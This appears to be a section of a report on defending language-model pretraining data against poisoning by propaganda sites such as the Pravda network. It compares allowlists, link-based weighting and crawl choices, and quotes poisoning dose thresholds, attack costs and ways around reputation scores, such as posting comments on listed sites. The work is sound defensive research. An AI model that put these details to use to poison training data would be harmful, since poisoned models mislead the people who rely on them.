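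If all 40,000 pages passed every filter and averaged an assumed 500 tokens, they would total 20 million tokens, or about 0.00013% of the English part of FineWeb, which has over 15 trillion. That is less than a seventh of the lowest dose Graf and colleagues tested, which left little bias after tuning. The page count is far above Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents, but that figure was for a trigger that nothing contradicts, while many other pages contradict the network's claims. The effect could be larger on obscure topics, or in languages where the network supplies a bigger share of the text.

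Reputation scores would catch some of this. A human rating identifies the network at once, and a link score should too, because few honest sites would link to it. But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to 162 Pravda sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. As the hub example showed, a single link from a very central site can greatly raise an unknown domain's link score.

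Blocking the Pravda network's domains is simple but incomplete. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding new domains and that its stories begin elsewhere, often on Russian state media sites. Those sites are old and widely linked. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million articles by state media in 136 countries from the FineWeb corpora. A developer who trusted sites for their age and links would exclude 40,000 Pravda pages but keep many of these state media articles.

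### What obscure sites add to a model

Every weight below 1 also removes honest text, and several experiments give an idea of how much that matters. Badoni, Chen and Wang, in *Hubs or Fringes?*, tested a method called WebGraphMix in June 2026. They scored 13.9 million hosts by their position in Common Crawl's graph of links. Their main score was betweenness, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others:

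betweenness(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v)/σ(s, t),

where σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from host s to host t, σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs of other hosts.

They then trained models on text from the most central hosts, the least central ones, or a mixture. The larger models had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. The table shows their average accuracy on 23 tasks.

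| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 39.8 |
| Central hosts only | 39.4 |
| Peripheral hosts only | 40.0 |
| Half central, half peripheral | 41.4 |
| Chosen by a text quality classifier | 42.3 |
| Half and half, combined with the quality score | 43.8 |

Restricting the corpus to central hosts didn't help, but mixing in peripheral ones did. On questions about science and facts, training on peripheral text alone gave a score of 35.4, compared with 33.9 for central text alone. Under a second measure of centrality, training on central text lowered reading comprehension scores by 2.4 points compared with a random sample. For a smaller model with 412 million parameters, the best mixture gained only 0.1 points over random text, and a gap of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

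Badoni and colleagues dropped the roughly 5% of documents whose host wasn't in the link graph, which probably included some of the most obscure sites, so "peripheral" here doesn't mean unknown or new. They also didn't add any text from an attacker for the experiment.

Yu and colleagues studied the same question at the crawling stage in Craw4LLM. In a simulation on 900 million English pages, they had different crawlers each select 20 million pages, then trained a 411-million-parameter model on each selection. The models' scores are scaled so that random guessing gives 0.

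| How the crawler chose pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Most incoming links first | 0.156 |
| At random | 0.175 |
| Highest quality score first (Craw4LLM) | 0.213 |
| Random sample from the top 10% of all 900 million pages by quality | 0.224 |

The crawler that chose pages by their links did worse than one that chose them at random, and it would have needed almost five times as many pages to match Craw4LLM. So links are a poor guide to how useful a page is for training, and a developer who weights pages by links for safety should expect worse performance.

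### Small languages and new publishers

Source lists can do particular damage in languages with little text. *The Digital Poisoners*, a blog post by Brandizzi, who works on training data, describes an attempt to count Pravda pages in 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents. The attempt began with a search for addresses containing "pravda" and ended with a list of 306 domains, which matched almost two million documents from 2024 alone.

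Much of that was probably honest journalism. The list matched 879,992 documents from 2020, two years before the network existed. A third of the matches were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian, and "Pravda" ("truth") is part of the name of a long-established Slovak daily and a leading Ukrainian news site. Brandizzi found that only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda. A developer who blocked the whole list could lose some of the best news writing in both languages.

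The same mistake may explain another of his findings. In Nemotron, a curated dataset from Nvidia, the high-quality part contained 30 matches per million documents and the low-quality part contained two. Brandizzi suspects that propaganda gets past the quality filters, but if most of the matches are real newspapers, the filters were right to rate them as high quality.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a more careful approach. Its developers built a multilingual model meant to treat smaller European languages fairly. They excluded the Pravda network and domains under EU sanctions, and filtered Russian text by topic. To their knowledge, they were the first to filter training data for state propaganda in this way. An official sanctions list is short and public, so it is unlikely to include a Slovak newspaper by accident, but it covers only outlets that a government has already investigated.

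No published work appears to measure how giving new publishers less weight affects a model. The damage would be hard to see in standard tests, which rarely include questions about last year's events or a subject that only one small site covers.

### Strict allowlists or broad crawls

The argument for a strict allowlist is that it gives unlisted sites zero weight instead of a low one. A low weight makes an attack harder, but an attacker who needs a few hundred exposures can probably still get them. An allowlist blocks every attack through unlisted sites, including domains that nobody has registered yet. The loss in general ability might be small. Gao and colleagues found that the largest 2% of hosts supply about two thirds of the DCLM corpus, and in the WebGraphMix experiment a model trained only on central hosts scored 0.4 points below one trained on a random sample.

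The strongest objection to source weighting is that attackers can move to the listed sites. In the priced example, excluding all new domains raises the cost of an attack only from $313 to $625, because attackers can still post comments on listed sites. Removing everything outsiders wrote would also remove wikis and forums, which are among the most useful sources on any list. An average over 23 tasks also gives little information about rare facts that appear on only one small site.

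Supporters of broad crawls can point to the gains from mixing central and peripheral text, and to languages in which vetted sites would provide very little training text. They can also argue that nobody is competent to choose the sites, because reviewers know the big news sites in widely spoken languages, and a strict list would mostly reproduce what they already read.

Benchmarks measure the gain from a broad crawl but don't detect a backdoor, so a developer who uses them to compare corpora will tend to favour the broader one. Older pages can also provide that gain. A gardener's site that a crawler captured in 2015 is just as obscure as one registered last month, and it is much less likely to contain text written for a language model. A developer could keep old captures of obscure sites at full weight and hold back only the new ones. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would still shut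 out new publishers until someone vetted them.
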